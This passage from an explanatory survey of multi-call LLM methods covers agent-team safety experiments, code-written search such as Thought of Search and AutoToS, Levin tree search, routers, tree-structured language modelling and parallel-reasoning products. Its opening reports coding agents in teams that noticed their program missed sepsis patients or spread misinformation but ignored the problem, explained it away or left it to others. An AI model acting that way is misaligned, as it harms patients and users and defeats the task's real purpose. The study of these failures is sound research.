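The likely reason is diffusion of responsibility. Coders tended to stay within their own subtasks, and some noticed a problem but ignored it, explained it away or left it to somebody else. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent ran the complete program on real data, whether any noticed that it missed patients, and whether any tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents, and on the sepsis task these differences accounted for 84 per cent of the single agent's advantage. This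 is a statistical association, and the calculation left out the teams with reviewers, so it explains the failure of review only indirectly.

In the second task, agents built a program that recommends news articles, and safety meant keeping misinformation out of its recommendations. The table shows how much each arrangement raised the safety score above the ordinary team's, averaged across five Claude models.

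| Arrangement | Sepsis, in points | News, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the whole program and could change any part of it. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing the work. With these two measures together, the sepsis teams matched or exceeded a single agent, and the news teams recovered about two-thirds of the gap. The three behaviours explained little of the difference on the news task, perhaps because teams noticed harm in only 7 per cent of ordinary runs, compared with 27 per cent on the sepsis task.

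A reviewer that checks one part at a time may miss a serious failure that appears only when the parts are combined, so a controller should include at least one call that tests the assembled result and is allowed to change it. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and their scores measure how agents balanced two conflicting goals. Mutual critique may work better when each part has a right answer that a reviewer can verify without seeing the rest.

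## Using fewer calls: search run by code, and calls made only when needed

Checks, votes and retries make a multi-call scheme more reliable by adding calls. When a problem has exact rules, the model can write one search program that solves any number of such problems without further calls. For other problems, the controller can save calls by skipping evaluations, branching less often, or using the multi-call scheme only for questions that seem to need it.

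### Letting the model write the search

In tree-of-thought search, the model proposes every step and scores every state. *Thought of Search* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2024) has the model write two short functions instead. The successor function takes a state and returns every state that one legal move can reach. The goal test checks whether a state solves the problem. An ordinary search program then uses these functions without calling the model. The same functions work for every problem of the same kind, so solving a thousand problems takes no more model calls than solving ten.

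How far a user can trust the results depends on two properties:

- *Soundness.* A successor function is sound if it never returns a state that the rules forbid, and a goal test is sound if it never accepts a state that isn't a solution. If both are sound, every solution the program finds is correct.
- *Completeness.* A successor function is complete if it returns every legal next state, and a goal test is complete if it accepts every solution. If both functions are sound and complete and the program searches every state, a failed search proves that the problem has no solution.

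Tree-of-thought search can fail because the model gets an equation wrong or overlooks a legal move, or because a narrow beam discards the only path to a solution.

In the Game of 24, a state is the list of remaining numbers. With the earlier limits of 36, 18 and 6 options for the three equations, and counting the starting state, the search covers at most

1 + 36 + 648 + 3,888 = 4,573 states,

few enough for a program to check them all.

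Katz and colleagues asked DeepSeek-Coder-33B, an open-weight model, for the successor function five times and got a correct one after two exchanges on average. In the conversation they published, the model's first goal test checked only whether the first number in the list was 24, so it would have accepted a state with both 24 and 1 left. The user asked how many numbers a goal state contains, and the model corrected the test.

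With each of the five successor functions, a simple breadth-first search took 3.6 to 6.9 seconds to process all 1,362 puzzles. It solved 1,361 and correctly reported that the other has no solution. A single GPT-4 call took about 7 seconds at the time. Katz and colleagues estimated that tree-of-thought search needs 60 calls per puzzle, which would be 81,720 calls for the same set.

Searches that call a model at every step still do worse on this game. Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* that one such search, modelled on the game-playing program AlphaZero, became less accurate as its budget grew. Their improved version reached 85.3 per cent accuracy.

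### Replacing human feedback with unit tests

The user who noticed the faulty goal test had to understand both the puzzle and the code. Cao, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Thought of Search*, automated this feedback with unit tests, which are small checks with known answers. Their system, AutoToS, works as follows:

1. The model writes a successor function and a goal test.
2. The controller runs the goal test on states with known answers. In the Game of 24, the test should accept a state that contains only 24 and reject one that contains 24 and 1.
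3. The controller runs a search on a few sample problems. It looks for functions that take more than a second or alter their input, and for searches that stop at a state that isn't a solution. The developer can add a simple rule, for instance that every move in the Game of 24 leaves one number fewer.
4. The controller compares the successor function's output with a list of known successors and looks for missing ones.

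When a test fails, the controller sends the model the state that caused the failure and prompts it to explain the mistake and rewrite the function. The limit is ten calls per function.

Cao and colleagues tested five models on five kinds of problem, with five runs each. The problems were the Game of 24, mini crosswords, Blocksworld, PrOntoQA (a set of logic questions) and Sokoban, in which the player pushes stones onto marked squares. The table shows the average number of calls for each kind of problem and the accuracy of GPT-4o's code before and after feedback.

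| Problem | Calls, GPT-4o | Calls, GPT-4o mini | Calls, GPT-4 with human feedback | GPT-4o's first code | GPT-4o's final code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 3.4 | 8.8 | 2.2 | 70% | 100% |
| PrOntoQA | 2.6 | 4.8 | 2.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Sokoban | 2.2 | 6.4 | not tested | 76% | 93% |
| Mini crosswords | 5.8 | 9.6 | 3.8 | 40% | 100% |
| Blocksworld | 2.0 | 10.0 | 3.8 | 100% | 100% |

The minimum is two calls, one for each function. In 23 of the 25 combinations of model and problem type, the best of the five runs produced code that solved every test problem. In the other two, the best code solved 83 per cent (GPT-4o mini on Blocksworld) and 82 per cent (Llama 3.1 70B on Sokoban).

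The crossword result is not comparable with the 20 per cent of games that tree-of-thought search solved, because the program was given possible answers to each clue and only had to fit them together. In the tree-of-thought search, GPT-4 had to generate the words itself.

Many of the coding mistakes were small misreadings of the rules. On Blocksworld, three models' code didn't check that the robot arm was empty before picking up a block, so a block already in the arm could vanish. In the Game of 24, two models' code dropped duplicate numbers. Feedback usually fixed these mistakes. But one of Llama 3.1 70B's Sokoban programs let stones pass through each other and solved none of the problems, even though it had passed every unit test. A check that no two objects share a square would have exposed the error.

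Passing the tests therefore doesn't prove that the code is sound, and Cao and colleagues checked every solution separately. Checking is usually easy for such problems, because a program can replay the moves and confirm that each one is legal.

### Problems that code cannot search

The method requires a state a program can store, moves it can list and a goal it can recognise. Yao and colleagues' writing task lacks most of these. Code can check that each paragraph ends with the required sentence, but it can't list all possible plans for a passage or decide whether the result is coherent. Most open questions have the same problem. For a two-hop question, no function can generate the missing fact from the wording alone, so the controller still needs a search engine or a model call.

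AutoToS also relies on the developer to define the format of a state. Cao and colleagues tested it only on problems where the program has access to the whole state and each move has one possible result.

Even with exact rules, a problem can have too many states to search blindly, and Cao and colleagues left out large problems for this reason. One solution is to have the model also write code that scores states. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) does this for problems written in PDDL, a standard language for describing planning tasks. The model writes ten candidate programs for each kind of problem, and the method keeps the best. Programs that chose the next move directly were faster on simple problems, while programs that scored states for a search solved more complex ones. Soundness was important for performance, but completeness was not always necessary.

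### Using the model's own probabilities instead of an evaluator

When the model has to propose the steps, the controller may still be able to do without evaluation calls, which made up 96 per cent of the calls in the detailed Game of 24 count above. A model already assigns a probability to every token it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole thought. Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, use these probabilities to guide an existing algorithm called Levin tree search. It always extends the state with the lowest cost,

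cost(s) = g(s) ÷ π(s),

where g(s) is the number of thoughts in the state and π(s) is the product of their probabilities. A state becomes more expensive as it gets longer or less likely.

Suppose the model gives one first thought, A, a probability of 0.51 and another, B, a probability of 0.49. After A, two continuations are equally likely. After B, the model is 90 per cent sure of each of the next two thoughts, which complete the correct solution. The search visits the states in order of cost:

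| State | Thoughts | Probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.51 | 1.96 |
| B | 1 | 0.49 | 2.04 |
| B and its likely next thought | 2 | 0.44 | 4.54 |
| The complete solution after B | 3 | 0.40 | 7.56 |
| A and either continuation | 2 | 0.26 | 7.84 |

The search finds the solution before it extends A any further. A depth-first search that follows the most probable thought would explore everything below A first. If one of those branches ended in a wrong answer, the depth-first search would return that answer.

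Pendurkar and Sharon prove that the search extends at most N states before it reaches a finished answer, where N is the smallest value of g(s) ÷ π(s) among the finished states. In the example, this limit is seven. The limit applies to reaching any finished answer, including a wrong one, and it is much looser for long thoughts. If a solution has three thoughts of 20 tokens each, and each token has a probability of 0.9, the solution has a probability of only 0.18 per cent and the limit is about 1,670 states.

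The controller has to sample each thought separately. If one call lists several thoughts, the probability of each depends on the ones before it, so the probabilities aren't comparable. The method also needs access to token probabilities, as do some of RAP's rewards.

The researchers compared Levin tree search with depth-first search on Blocksworld, PrOntoQA and a task of sorting five numbers by swapping pairs, using four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Levin tree search was more accurate in 21 of the 28 combinations of model and task and equally accurate in the other seven. The largest gain was on PrOntoQA with Llama 3.1 8B, from 49.0 to 70.4 per cent. Beam search did well on easy problems but ran out of budget on harder ones.

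Most of the scores were still low. The best result on two-move Blocksworld problems was 33.3 per cent, while code written by GPT-4o solved every Blocksworld problem in Cao and colleagues' test. A better search order reduces the number of calls, but it can't make up for a model that rarely proposes the right move.

### Planning with a stored world model

RAP and LATS call a model while they plan, either to predict what an action will do or to judge its result. The planner in *GATS* (Williams and Nowicki, 2026) predicts what an action will do from stored knowledge where it can. It first looks for a written rule that states when the action is possible and what it changes. If there is none, it uses the most frequent result in logs of earlier runs. It calls a model only if the logs don't help either, and saves the answer for later. It also merges different sequences of actions that lead to the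 same state, so it doesn't search that state twice.

On 100 synthetic planning tasks with dead ends and limited resources, GATS succeeded every time and made no model calls during planning. With the same search budget, LATS succeeded on 92 per cent of the tasks and made about 37 calls per task, although another table in the paper lists about 60. ReAct, which chooses actions without a search, succeeded on 64 per cent with 13 calls per task.

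The comparison strongly favours GATS because the researchers supplied exact rules for every action, while LATS relied on a model. A simple planner that used the same rules and always took the best-looking action also succeeded every time. The experiment therefore shows that a planner with complete rules doesn't need a model, but it provides little evidence about the benefits of GATS's particular search. The source of the LATS figures is also unclear, because Williams and Nowicki say they used Llama 3.2, but the command they publish for reproducing the results selects a "mock" backend.

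GATS made about 50 model calls during a one-time setup. For settings without complete rules, Williams and Nowicki expect about 10 per cent of predictions to need a model call, but they have not measured this.

### Branching only at uncertain steps

An ordinary tree search generates several candidates at every step, even when the next step is obvious. *Chain-in-Tree* generates one candidate first, then makes another model call to rate from 1 to 4 how necessary that step is. If the step seems unavoidable, the controller adds it and continues without branching. Otherwise, it generates the remaining candidates and searches as usual.

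The next table gives results for Qwen3-32B on 100 problems from each of two datasets. The call counts include only calls that generate steps, while the hours also include evaluation and judging.

| Method | GSM8K: calls | Hours | Correct | MATH-500: calls | Hours | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 100 | 0.96 | 96% | 100 | 1.61 | 79% |
| Tree search, branching at every step | 738 | 2.25 | 98% | 1,266 | 20.96 | 87% |
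| Tree search, branching when needed | 160 | 0.51 | 97% | 253 | 4.57 | 86% |

On MATH-500, selective branching kept seven of the eight points that tree search had gained over a chain of thought, and took about a fifth of the time tree search did. It still took nearly three times as long as a chain of thought. On GSM8K, a single chain already solved almost every problem, so search could add little.

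Making fewer calls this way depends on a good judge. When Llama 3 8B both solved the MATH-500 problems and judged the steps, accuracy was 27 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for ordinary tree search and 34 per cent for a plain chain. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, accuracy was 36 per cent. A weak judge tends to label too many steps as unavoidable, so the search misses alternatives it needed.

The controller can also sample several next steps and branch only if they disagree, without asking for a rating. This was less reliable, and in one setting it used 38 per cent more generating calls than ordinary tree search because a few problems produced very long solutions.

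### Choosing a scheme for each question

A controller can also decide, for each question, whether to search more than once. In the multi-hop comparison by Li and colleagues described earlier, repeated searching often used about three times as many tokens as a single search. With GPT-OSS-120B, a single search was enough for 53 per cent of the questions, and none of the methods solved another 14 per cent. More searching clearly improved the answer for only 14 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B.

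Li and colleagues therefore built a router, a small program that runs after the first search and decides whether to continue. It uses six features of the result and makes no model calls. Its main signal is how well the retrieved passages match the question. By a standard measure of importance, the best passage's score and the gap between it and the fifth-best score account for 73 per cent of the router's decisions. The length of the draft answer and a simple confidence score account for another 24 per cent. The type and wording of the question account for only 3 per cent, so whether a question looks multi-hop has little effect on the decision.

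There are two versions. The two-way router chooses between keeping the first answer and running a scheme called PRUNE, in which the model suggests up to two bridge entities, the controller searches for each, and the model answers again. It runs PRUNE if it estimates at least a 20 per cent chance of a clear improvement. The three-way router can also choose IRCoT. It predicts the F1 score of each option, here on a scale from 0 to 1, and picks the option with the highest value of

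predicted F1 − λ × expected tokens,

where λ sets how much accuracy a token has to buy.

For the question about the spouse of *Young Man Luther*'s author, the three-way router predicted an F1 of 0.33 and 3,819 tokens for PRUNE, and an F1 of 0.36 and 4,315 tokens for IRCoT. Subtracting λ = 0.0001 per token from each F1 gives −0.05 for PRUNE and −0.07 for IRCoT. The router therefore chose PRUNE, which returned the correct answer, Joan Erikson.

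On the Achaemenid question, the two-way router gave PRUNE only a 16 per cent chance of helping and kept the answer "I don't know". This saved tokens, since PRUNE would have failed too. The three-way router chose IRCoT, which got the right answer.

The table shows averages over six models and three datasets, weighted by the number of questions, with F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | F1 | Tokens per question |
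|---|---|---|
| Single search | 50 | 1,200 |
| Two-way router | 52 | 1,500 |
| Self-ask on every question | 52 | 3,200 |
| PRUNE on every question | 55 | 3,500 |
| Three-way router | 56 | 2,200 |
| IRCoT on every question | 59 | 3,900 |

The two-way router keeps about 40 per cent of the improvement that PRUNE adds to a single search, using 15 per cent of the extra tokens. Li and colleagues say that it keeps most of PRUNE's accuracy, but most of that accuracy comes from the single search. The three-way router keeps nearly two-thirds of IRCoT's improvement with just over a third of the extra tokens. Both routers do better than choosing questions at random, which would on average give 15 per cent of the improvement for 15 per cent of the extra tokens.

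The best choice depends on the model. With GPT-OSS-120B on MuSiQue, the three-way router scored 51.0, while IRCoT on every question scored 45.5 and used almost twice as many tokens. More searching can evidently turn right answers into wrong ones. With Llama-3.1-8B on 2Wiki, IRCoT on every question scored 53.2, the router 48.7 and a single search 30.7, so a developer who cares mainly about accuracy might prefer IRCoT to the router.

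The table doesn't count the runs needed to train the router. A developer has to run every option on a set of questions with known answers, so training is worthwhile only if enough similar questions follow.

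## Search inside one long generation

A router saves calls by running a multi-call scheme only on some questions. Searching within a single completion also saves calls. For the earlier Game of 24 puzzle with 4, 9, 10 and 13, a model might write that 4 + 9 = 13 leaves 10, 13 and 13, try a few combinations, note that none makes 24, and return to the starting numbers to try 13 − 9. The proposals, evaluation and backtracking are then all in one text. Unlike a controller, the model can't delete a failed branch, so the branch stays in the context for everything the model writes later.

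### Writing out a tree in one response

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Tree-Search Ability of Large Language Models*, used a prompt to get GPT-4 to carry out a tree search within a single generation. In the system message, which gives general instructions before the question, they described tree search and told the model to act as an assistant that is good at it. One version specified a breadth-first search and another a depth-first search.

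They tested the prompts on four puzzles. In one, the solver has two unmarked bottles of known capacity and must measure out an exact amount of water within a set number of operations. The table shows results for prompts without worked examples. The costs come from applying the earlier price formula to the average token counts, assuming that a current model would use as many tokens as GPT-4 did.

| Method | Correct | Input tokens | Output tokens | GPT-4, August 2023 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
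|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 54.8% | 472 | 335 | $0.034 | $0.017 |
| Depth-first, one response | 53.7% | 671 | 877 | $0.073 | $0.040 |
| Breadth-first, one response | 74.4% | 756 | 1,014 | $0.084 | $0.047 |
| Tree-of-thought search, b = 1 | 8.5% | 4,244 | 375 | $0.150 | $0.049 |
| Tree-of-thought search, b = 5 | 37.8% | 9,096 | 1,168 | $0.343 | $0.119 |

Tree-of-thought search did badly on this puzzle because GPT-4 could not judge the positions of the bottles without examples. It did better on the other puzzles, where a wide beam often reached high accuracy at a high cost. Overall, the breadth-first response cost roughly half to two-thirds less than tree-of-thought search for similar accuracy. The depth-first version was unreliable without worked examples but generally did best with them, except on a puzzle that asked for the smallest possible area.

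The price advantage depended on how providers charged in 2023. Most of the tokens in tree-of-thought search were input, because every call repeated the instructions. In the bottle puzzle, the breadth-first response cost 44 per cent less than the narrow tree at GPT-4's prices. It would cost only 5 per cent less at Fable 5.2's prices, because output there is five times as expensive as input. Prompt caching could make the narrow tree cheaper, but it would still be the worse choice here.

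### Learning to search from examples and from rewards

A model can also learn from examples how to search. Zhang, Ye and colleagues collected searches written out by GPT-4 and used them to fine-tune two LLaMA 2 models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. These models outperformed versions trained on ordinary chains of thought by an average of 40.6 per cent and 38.5 per cent respectively.

The examples can come from an external search as well. Wei, Zhang and colleagues describe training loops in which Monte Carlo tree search finds good solutions and developers then fine-tune the model on them. During a search, a reward only guides the choice of steps for one problem, but in training it changes the model's parameters and so affects later problems too. A developer can therefore run a compute-heavy search once, during training, instead of for every question.

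Reinforcement learning doesn't need an example of a search at all. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and each attempt receives a reward rᵢ, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes the text of an attempt more or less likely according to

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards.

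If two of eight attempts are correct, the correct ones score about +1.73 and the others about −0.58. If the correct attempts contain a passage that checks a sum or abandons a poor start, such passages become more likely in future, although nobody labelled them as useful. If all eight attempts fail, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem, so training requires a model that already solves some problems by chance.

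### Tree-structured language modelling

Reasoning models write their search as one long sequence of text, in which unrelated branches follow one another. In *TSLM* (tree-structured language modelling), Kim, Doo and Seo (2026) trained a model to write a tree instead.

The model learns to list several next steps for a position and to put a marker after each, showing whether the step can be extended, is a dead end, or reaches the goal. For the numbers 4 and 6 in the Game of 24, the list might contain 4 + 6 = 10, marked a dead end, and 4 × 6 = 24, marked the goal. For puzzles with fixed rules, a program can generate complete trees as training examples. For GSM8K, the researchers had a language model suggest alternative steps and added the known solution as one of the branches.

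When the model writes a step, its context contains the steps that led there and the alternatives already listed at the same point, but no other branches. Including the alternatives helps the model avoid repeating them.

To solve a new problem, the system works as follows:

1. The model lists possible next steps, each with its marker.
2. The controller reads the markers and copies each branch that can be extended into a separate sequence.
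3. The model extends these sequences in parallel. They start with the same text, so the server can reuse its computation for the shared prefix.
4. The process repeats until a step has the goal marker or no branches remain.

Kim and colleagues describe this as search within a single generation process, but they acknowledge that copying the branches involves several calls. The method still needs a small controller. It replaces the separate evaluator with the markers and removes the repeated sampling of proposals.

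The experiment compared four ways of training Llama-3-8B. *Single path* training used only correct solutions. *Full trace* training used the whole search, including failed branches, written out as one line of text. The other two were GRPO and TSLM. For tree-of-thought search, an external search ran on the single-path model, and a problem counted as solved if any of the first 100 endings was correct. The other methods had one attempt at each problem.

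| Task | Single path | Full trace | GRPO | TSLM | Tree-of-thought, any of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 17.0% | 47.0% | 15.0% | 100% | 32.0% |
| Grid navigation, up to 10×10 | 78.2% | 99.7% | 24.0% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Grid navigation, up to 20×20 | 33.0% | 81.1% | 6.0% | 91.5% | 42.7% |
| GSM8K | 55.8% | 55.9% | 60.8% | 61.6% | 62.3% |
| PrOntoQA | 99.7% | 97.5% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

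The most informative comparison is between TSLM and the model trained on the full trace, because both learned from failed as well as successful branches, but only TSLM left unrelated branches out of the context. TSLM scored 53 points higher on the Game of 24. Keeping dead ends in the context may therefore make a long search in one text less accurate. Similarly, the multi-hop systems in an earlier section did better when later calls did not include old reasoning.

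The comparison with tree-of-thought search is weaker evidence. The model that proposed the search steps was trained only on single correct solutions, so it was not trained to list alternatives. On GSM8K, a correct answer appeared among 100 endings only 6.5 percentage points more often than in one attempt, which suggests that the branches were nearly all alike. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Tree-of-thought search scores 17 per cent on the Game of 24 in the text but 32 per cent in the table, and the conclusion gives lower figures than the table for both methods on the large grids.

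On GSM8K, TSLM also reached its final accuracy in much less time than tree-of-thought search, and in less time than the full trace. When Kim and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any ending was correct for TSLM too, it reached 67.2 per cent, or 71.1 per cent with ten branches per step instead of five.

TSLM also stopped without an answer on 97 of 100 impossible Game of 24 puzzles, while the single-path and GRPO models always gave an invalid one. Stopping is a useful sign that a puzzle has no solution, but it doesn't prove it, as a complete search in code would. The method's main drawback is longer training examples, because a whole tree contains many more steps than one solution. It also needs problems whose solutions can be verified, so it is hard to apply to creative writing.

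### Whether the written search decides the answer

A reasoning model may write out a search and then choose its answer on other grounds. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, tested for this with a two-player board game. Players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a 4×9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The researchers ran a tournament of 1,404 games among 27 models and had GPT-5 extract every move that a model considered in its reasoning, which gave them 9,696 search trees from 14 models.

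Models with larger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B also built larger trees and won more at its high reasoning setting than at its medium one, although the extra reasoning may have helped in other ways. The number of first moves a model considered predicted its win rate, but looking further ahead made no measurable difference once the researchers controlled for that number. The models looked an average of 1.8 moves ahead, counting both players' moves, while earlier research had put human players at four to six.

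The researchers then compared two explanations of how models choose a move. Suppose move A leads to a position worth 5 points by a simple scoring rule, but the opponent's best reply reduces it to −3. Move B leads to a position worth 2, and the best reply reduces it to 1. A player who uses the whole tree chooses B, while a player who looks only at the position right after each move chooses A.

The short-sighted rule predicted the moves better for every model analysed. When only one of the two rules predicted a move correctly, it was the short-sighted rule in 1,236 cases and the full-tree rule in 512. Removing paragraphs from the reasoning also showed that the chosen move depended mainly on the paragraphs about immediate moves. The models might still use more of their search than these results suggest, because a simple scoring rule may misjudge deep positions differently from the model. An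 external controller's code, by contrast, passes the deep scores back up the tree and picks the move with the best resulting score, though that move can still be poor if the scores are wrong.

Direct tests of current reasoning models on the Game of 24 and mini crosswords are rare. *StyleBench* (2025) includes a case study of one Game of 24 puzzle (2, 2, 7 and 10), in which GPT-OSS-120B gave no answer with four of five prompting styles, including chain of thought and tree of thoughts. But the study counts "no solution" as correct, even though (7 + 10 ÷ 2) × 2 = 24, so a model with 3 billion parameters is ranked best. The tests on multi-hop questions described earlier are better evidence, and they mostly favour a single call.

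### One completion compared with an external controller

| Part of the search | External controller | One long completion |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of branches | Code applies a fixed rule to the scores | The model chooses as it writes |
| Evaluator | A separate call, another model or ordinary code | The same model, with its earlier reasoning in view |
| Billing | Input and output of every call | The prompt once, and all the reasoning as output |
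| Parallel work | Branches at the same level | None, because each token depends on the ones before it |
| Inspection and stopping | Every state and score, with a chance to stop between calls | Often only a summary, and a limit on length |

Within a single completion, the model can change the size of a step, return to any earlier idea or stop after one attempt, even if no developer planned for it. It can also use what it learned in a failed branch, whereas a separate call has that information only if the controller includes it.

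When a model checks a step in the same text where it argued for that step, it may repeat the argument. An external controller can instead send only the result to a fresh call, or run code that doesn't rely on the earlier reasoning. Some products let a model run code in the middle of its reasoning, which makes the two approaches less distinct.

A long completion can also be slow because its tokens are generated one after another. At 100 tokens per second, 20,000 tokens of reasoning take 200 seconds, while ten parallel branches of 2,000 tokens each could finish in 20 seconds, plus scoring time.

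The provider determines how much of a model's reasoning an outside program can inspect. Chen, Li and colleagues had to leave out 13 of their 27 models because the companies returned only summaries, which omit intermediate steps. A developer who gets only a summary can't tell which branches the model tried or why it dropped them. With an open-weight model, a controller can read the reasoning as it appears and interrupt it.

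### Where outside coordination still helps

A single completion must fit into one context window, which long research tasks can exceed. *TreeFlex* (2026) gives an agent a tree for organising its work and lets the agent decide how to move around it. The paper compares this method with ReAct, which keeps one continuous history, and with FoldAgent, another agent method. After reinforcement learning, each method answered each of 150 research questions eight times.

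| Method | Average accuracy | At least one of eight correct |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, same context limit | 41.5% | 56.0% |
| ReAct, limit of 254,000 tokens | 42.7% | 54.7% |
| FoldAgent, same context limit | 42.8% | 55.3% |
| TreeFlex | 48.8% | 66.0% |

Giving ReAct a longer context barely helped, even though some of its runs used the extra space. But TreeFlex also searched more, making 8.9 searches on the easiest questions and 29.9 on the hardest, while ReAct made fewer than four at every level of difficulty. Part of TreeFlex's improvement over ReAct probably comes from looking up more information, which the tree may have made manageable.

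*TreeSeeker* (2026) keeps more of the control outside the model. Before each action, a controller decides whether to continue the current line of web search, abandon it or return to another, and the system regularly summarises each branch. It did better on the XBench-DS test than Flash-Searcher, a strong open-source system, while using fewer tokens and tool calls. It still used more resources than LATS and several lighter systems.

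Program search with an automatic scorer is another good case, because the scores come from running the candidates rather than from a model's ratings. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) presents Arbor, a system that stores competing research ideas in a tree, runs each in isolation and compares the results. In the six runs with complete cost records, Arbor used 20 to 43 million tokens, a similar scale to agents that followed a single line of work. It achieved larger gains than those agents on most tasks.

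Arbor also guards against the misleadingly high scores seen in earlier searches. An idea that improves the score on the development data may fit that data by accident or still be worse than the best version so far, so Arbor adds a change to the final program only after it also passes a check on separate data. On most tasks, many more ideas improved the development score than were accepted.

For very long tasks with a known procedure, such as the million-move Tower of Hanoi, separate calls also let the controller check each step and keep the context short.

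### Parallel reasoning in products

Some products now coordinate several lines of reasoning behind a single prompt. *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) describes a mode that explores several hypotheses at once. BusinessGhana's *Google rolls out Gemini Deep Think AI* groups an earlier version with a multi-agent system from xAI and describes several leading laboratories as moving in this direction. The user sends one message and receives one reply, but the provider may have used as much computation as many calls would.

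These modes can score much higher than ordinary ones, but the published figures don't isolate the effect of parallel reasoning. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, Google reported 45.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Deep Think, which could run code. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* lists 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro at its high thinking setting and 84.6 per cent for the February 2026 version of Deep Think. Both versions of Deep Think reason in parallel, so the rise of nearly 40 points between them must have come largely from other changes, unless Google also greatly increased the number of parallel lines of reasoning.

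Such a mode can require a lot of computation. Google at first limited paying users of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think to five queries a day, and later raised the limit to ten. According to InfoQ (2025), some users thought the limit meant that a query cost about as much as running many ordinary models in parallel.

Developers can also add coordination on top of long generations. Google DeepMind (2026) plotted Deep Think's score on a set of PhD-level mathematics exercises against the computation it used. The score rose unevenly to about 38 per cent, while the company's research agent Aletheia reached about 46 per cent. The higher score would be strong evidence that the agent's extra structure helps if Aletheia used no more computation than the longest Deep Think runs.

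### One prompt per problem

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced 722 papers of new results on 372 open problems, produced by an unreleased model. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, a single agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) also says that most problems took one prompt. Someone with a hard problem may therefore no longer need to write a controller that splits it up, scores partial solutions and decides where to branch.

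A single prompt to an agent may involve more than one model call, since the agent's software may call the model many times and the model may run several attempts in parallel. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation per result. They estimate very roughly that this uses 1 to 20 million tokens and costs $100 to $1,000, which they say rules out a swarm of 10,000 agents.

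A smaller team is still possible. If the three hours are waiting time and the model wrote most of the tokens, the low estimate implies about 93 tokens per second, which a single stream could plausibly reach. The high estimate implies about 1,850 per second, which would probably take several streams in parallel. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complained that OpenAI had not explained its procedure, including whether the model wrote each proof in one go or revised it repeatedly. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, along with condensed summaries of the attempts.

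The cost per result also excludes failed attempts. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and reported results on about 9 per cent of them. If each failed attempt used as much computation as a successful one, the cost per successful problem was nearly 11 times higher, or roughly $1,100 to $11,000. OpenAI also made an exception to its standard procedure for one of the most important results, a proof that part of the region where the Riemann zeta function might have zeros contains none. Leech and colleagues infer that this result took far more than three hours.
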